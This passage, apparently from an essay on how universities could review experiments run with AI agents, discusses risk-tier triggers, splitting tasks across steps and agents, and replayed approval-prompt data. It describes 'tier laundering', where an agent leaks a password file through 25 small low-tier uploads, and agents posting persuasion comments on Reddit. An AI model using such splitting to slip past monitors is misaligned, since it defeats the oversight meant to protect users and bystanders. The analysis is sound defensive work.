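Bahidika describes the same trick with single actions and calls it tier laundering. For example, an agent reads a file of passwords once and then makes 25 small uploads. Each step has a low tier, but together they leak the passwords. Bahidika proposes a defence but hasn't tested it. The defence keeps running totals of recent activity and looks for known patterns, then uses the highest of three tiers: the action's own, the one for any matching pattern, and the one the totals have reached.

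A university could likewise add up the people affected by one team's experiments with the same purpose over twelve months. It should add them up across agents too. Hsu and colleagues point out that one agent can retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, together doing something none of them can do alone.

However, honest caution looks just like splitting. A team that e-mails five hall owners before e-mailing five hundred is following the advice in earlier sections, and a rule that graded its first five e-mails as five hundred would punish it. One answer is to have teams register the whole plan at the start. The university would grade the first stage at its own size and each later stage on the running total, when the reviewer could also read the earlier results. A team that registered only the small stage and later came back with a bigger one would still be graded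 on the total.

A register would also reveal unintended overlaps, which only somebody who can see every department's plans would notice. If twelve departments each have an agent e-mail the same 300 hall owners, each owner gets twelve strange e-mails, even though no department has split up its task.

### What the replay of approval prompts can't show

Almost all the evidence on how often a reversibility rule interrupts harmless work comes from approval prompts for single calls. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times over 1,209 harmless runs, and the read/write rule would have asked 1,895 times.

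The difference is small, but both rules interrupt the agents often. The guard would have paused about 22% of the agents' calls in those runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Prompting only for the most severe actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087 but covered only 9 of the 29 harmful actions instead of all 29.

These numbers are of little use for predicting how a trigger would work on whole experiments. The 1,209 runs come from simulated tasks in seven domains, such as banking and office work, and runs in one domain presumably share much the same tools. A trigger grades each set-up once, so it might have made about seven decisions, compared with the 1,904 prompts counted in the replay. That is far too few to estimate how many harmless experiments a trigger would send to review.

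The replay also had nobody answering the prompts. It kept counting after each one as if the agent had continued, although a refusal could have changed everything that followed. A prompt takes someone a few seconds in the middle of a task, while a review can take weeks before the task begins, so a rate of interruption that is tolerable for prompts could be far too high for reviews.

The harms also differ. In the replay, an attacker manipulated the agent into taking an action its user didn't want. In the Reddit persuasion experiment, the agents posted the kind of comments the researchers wanted, so a prompt before each one would have gone to the people who had planned them.

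A university could get better evidence with little effort by applying its trigger to last year's experiments without acting on the results. It would learn what share of the experiments would have gone to each outcome, and whether those that led to complaints would have reached a reviewer. Complaints are an imperfect guide, since bystanders often never learn about the experiment.
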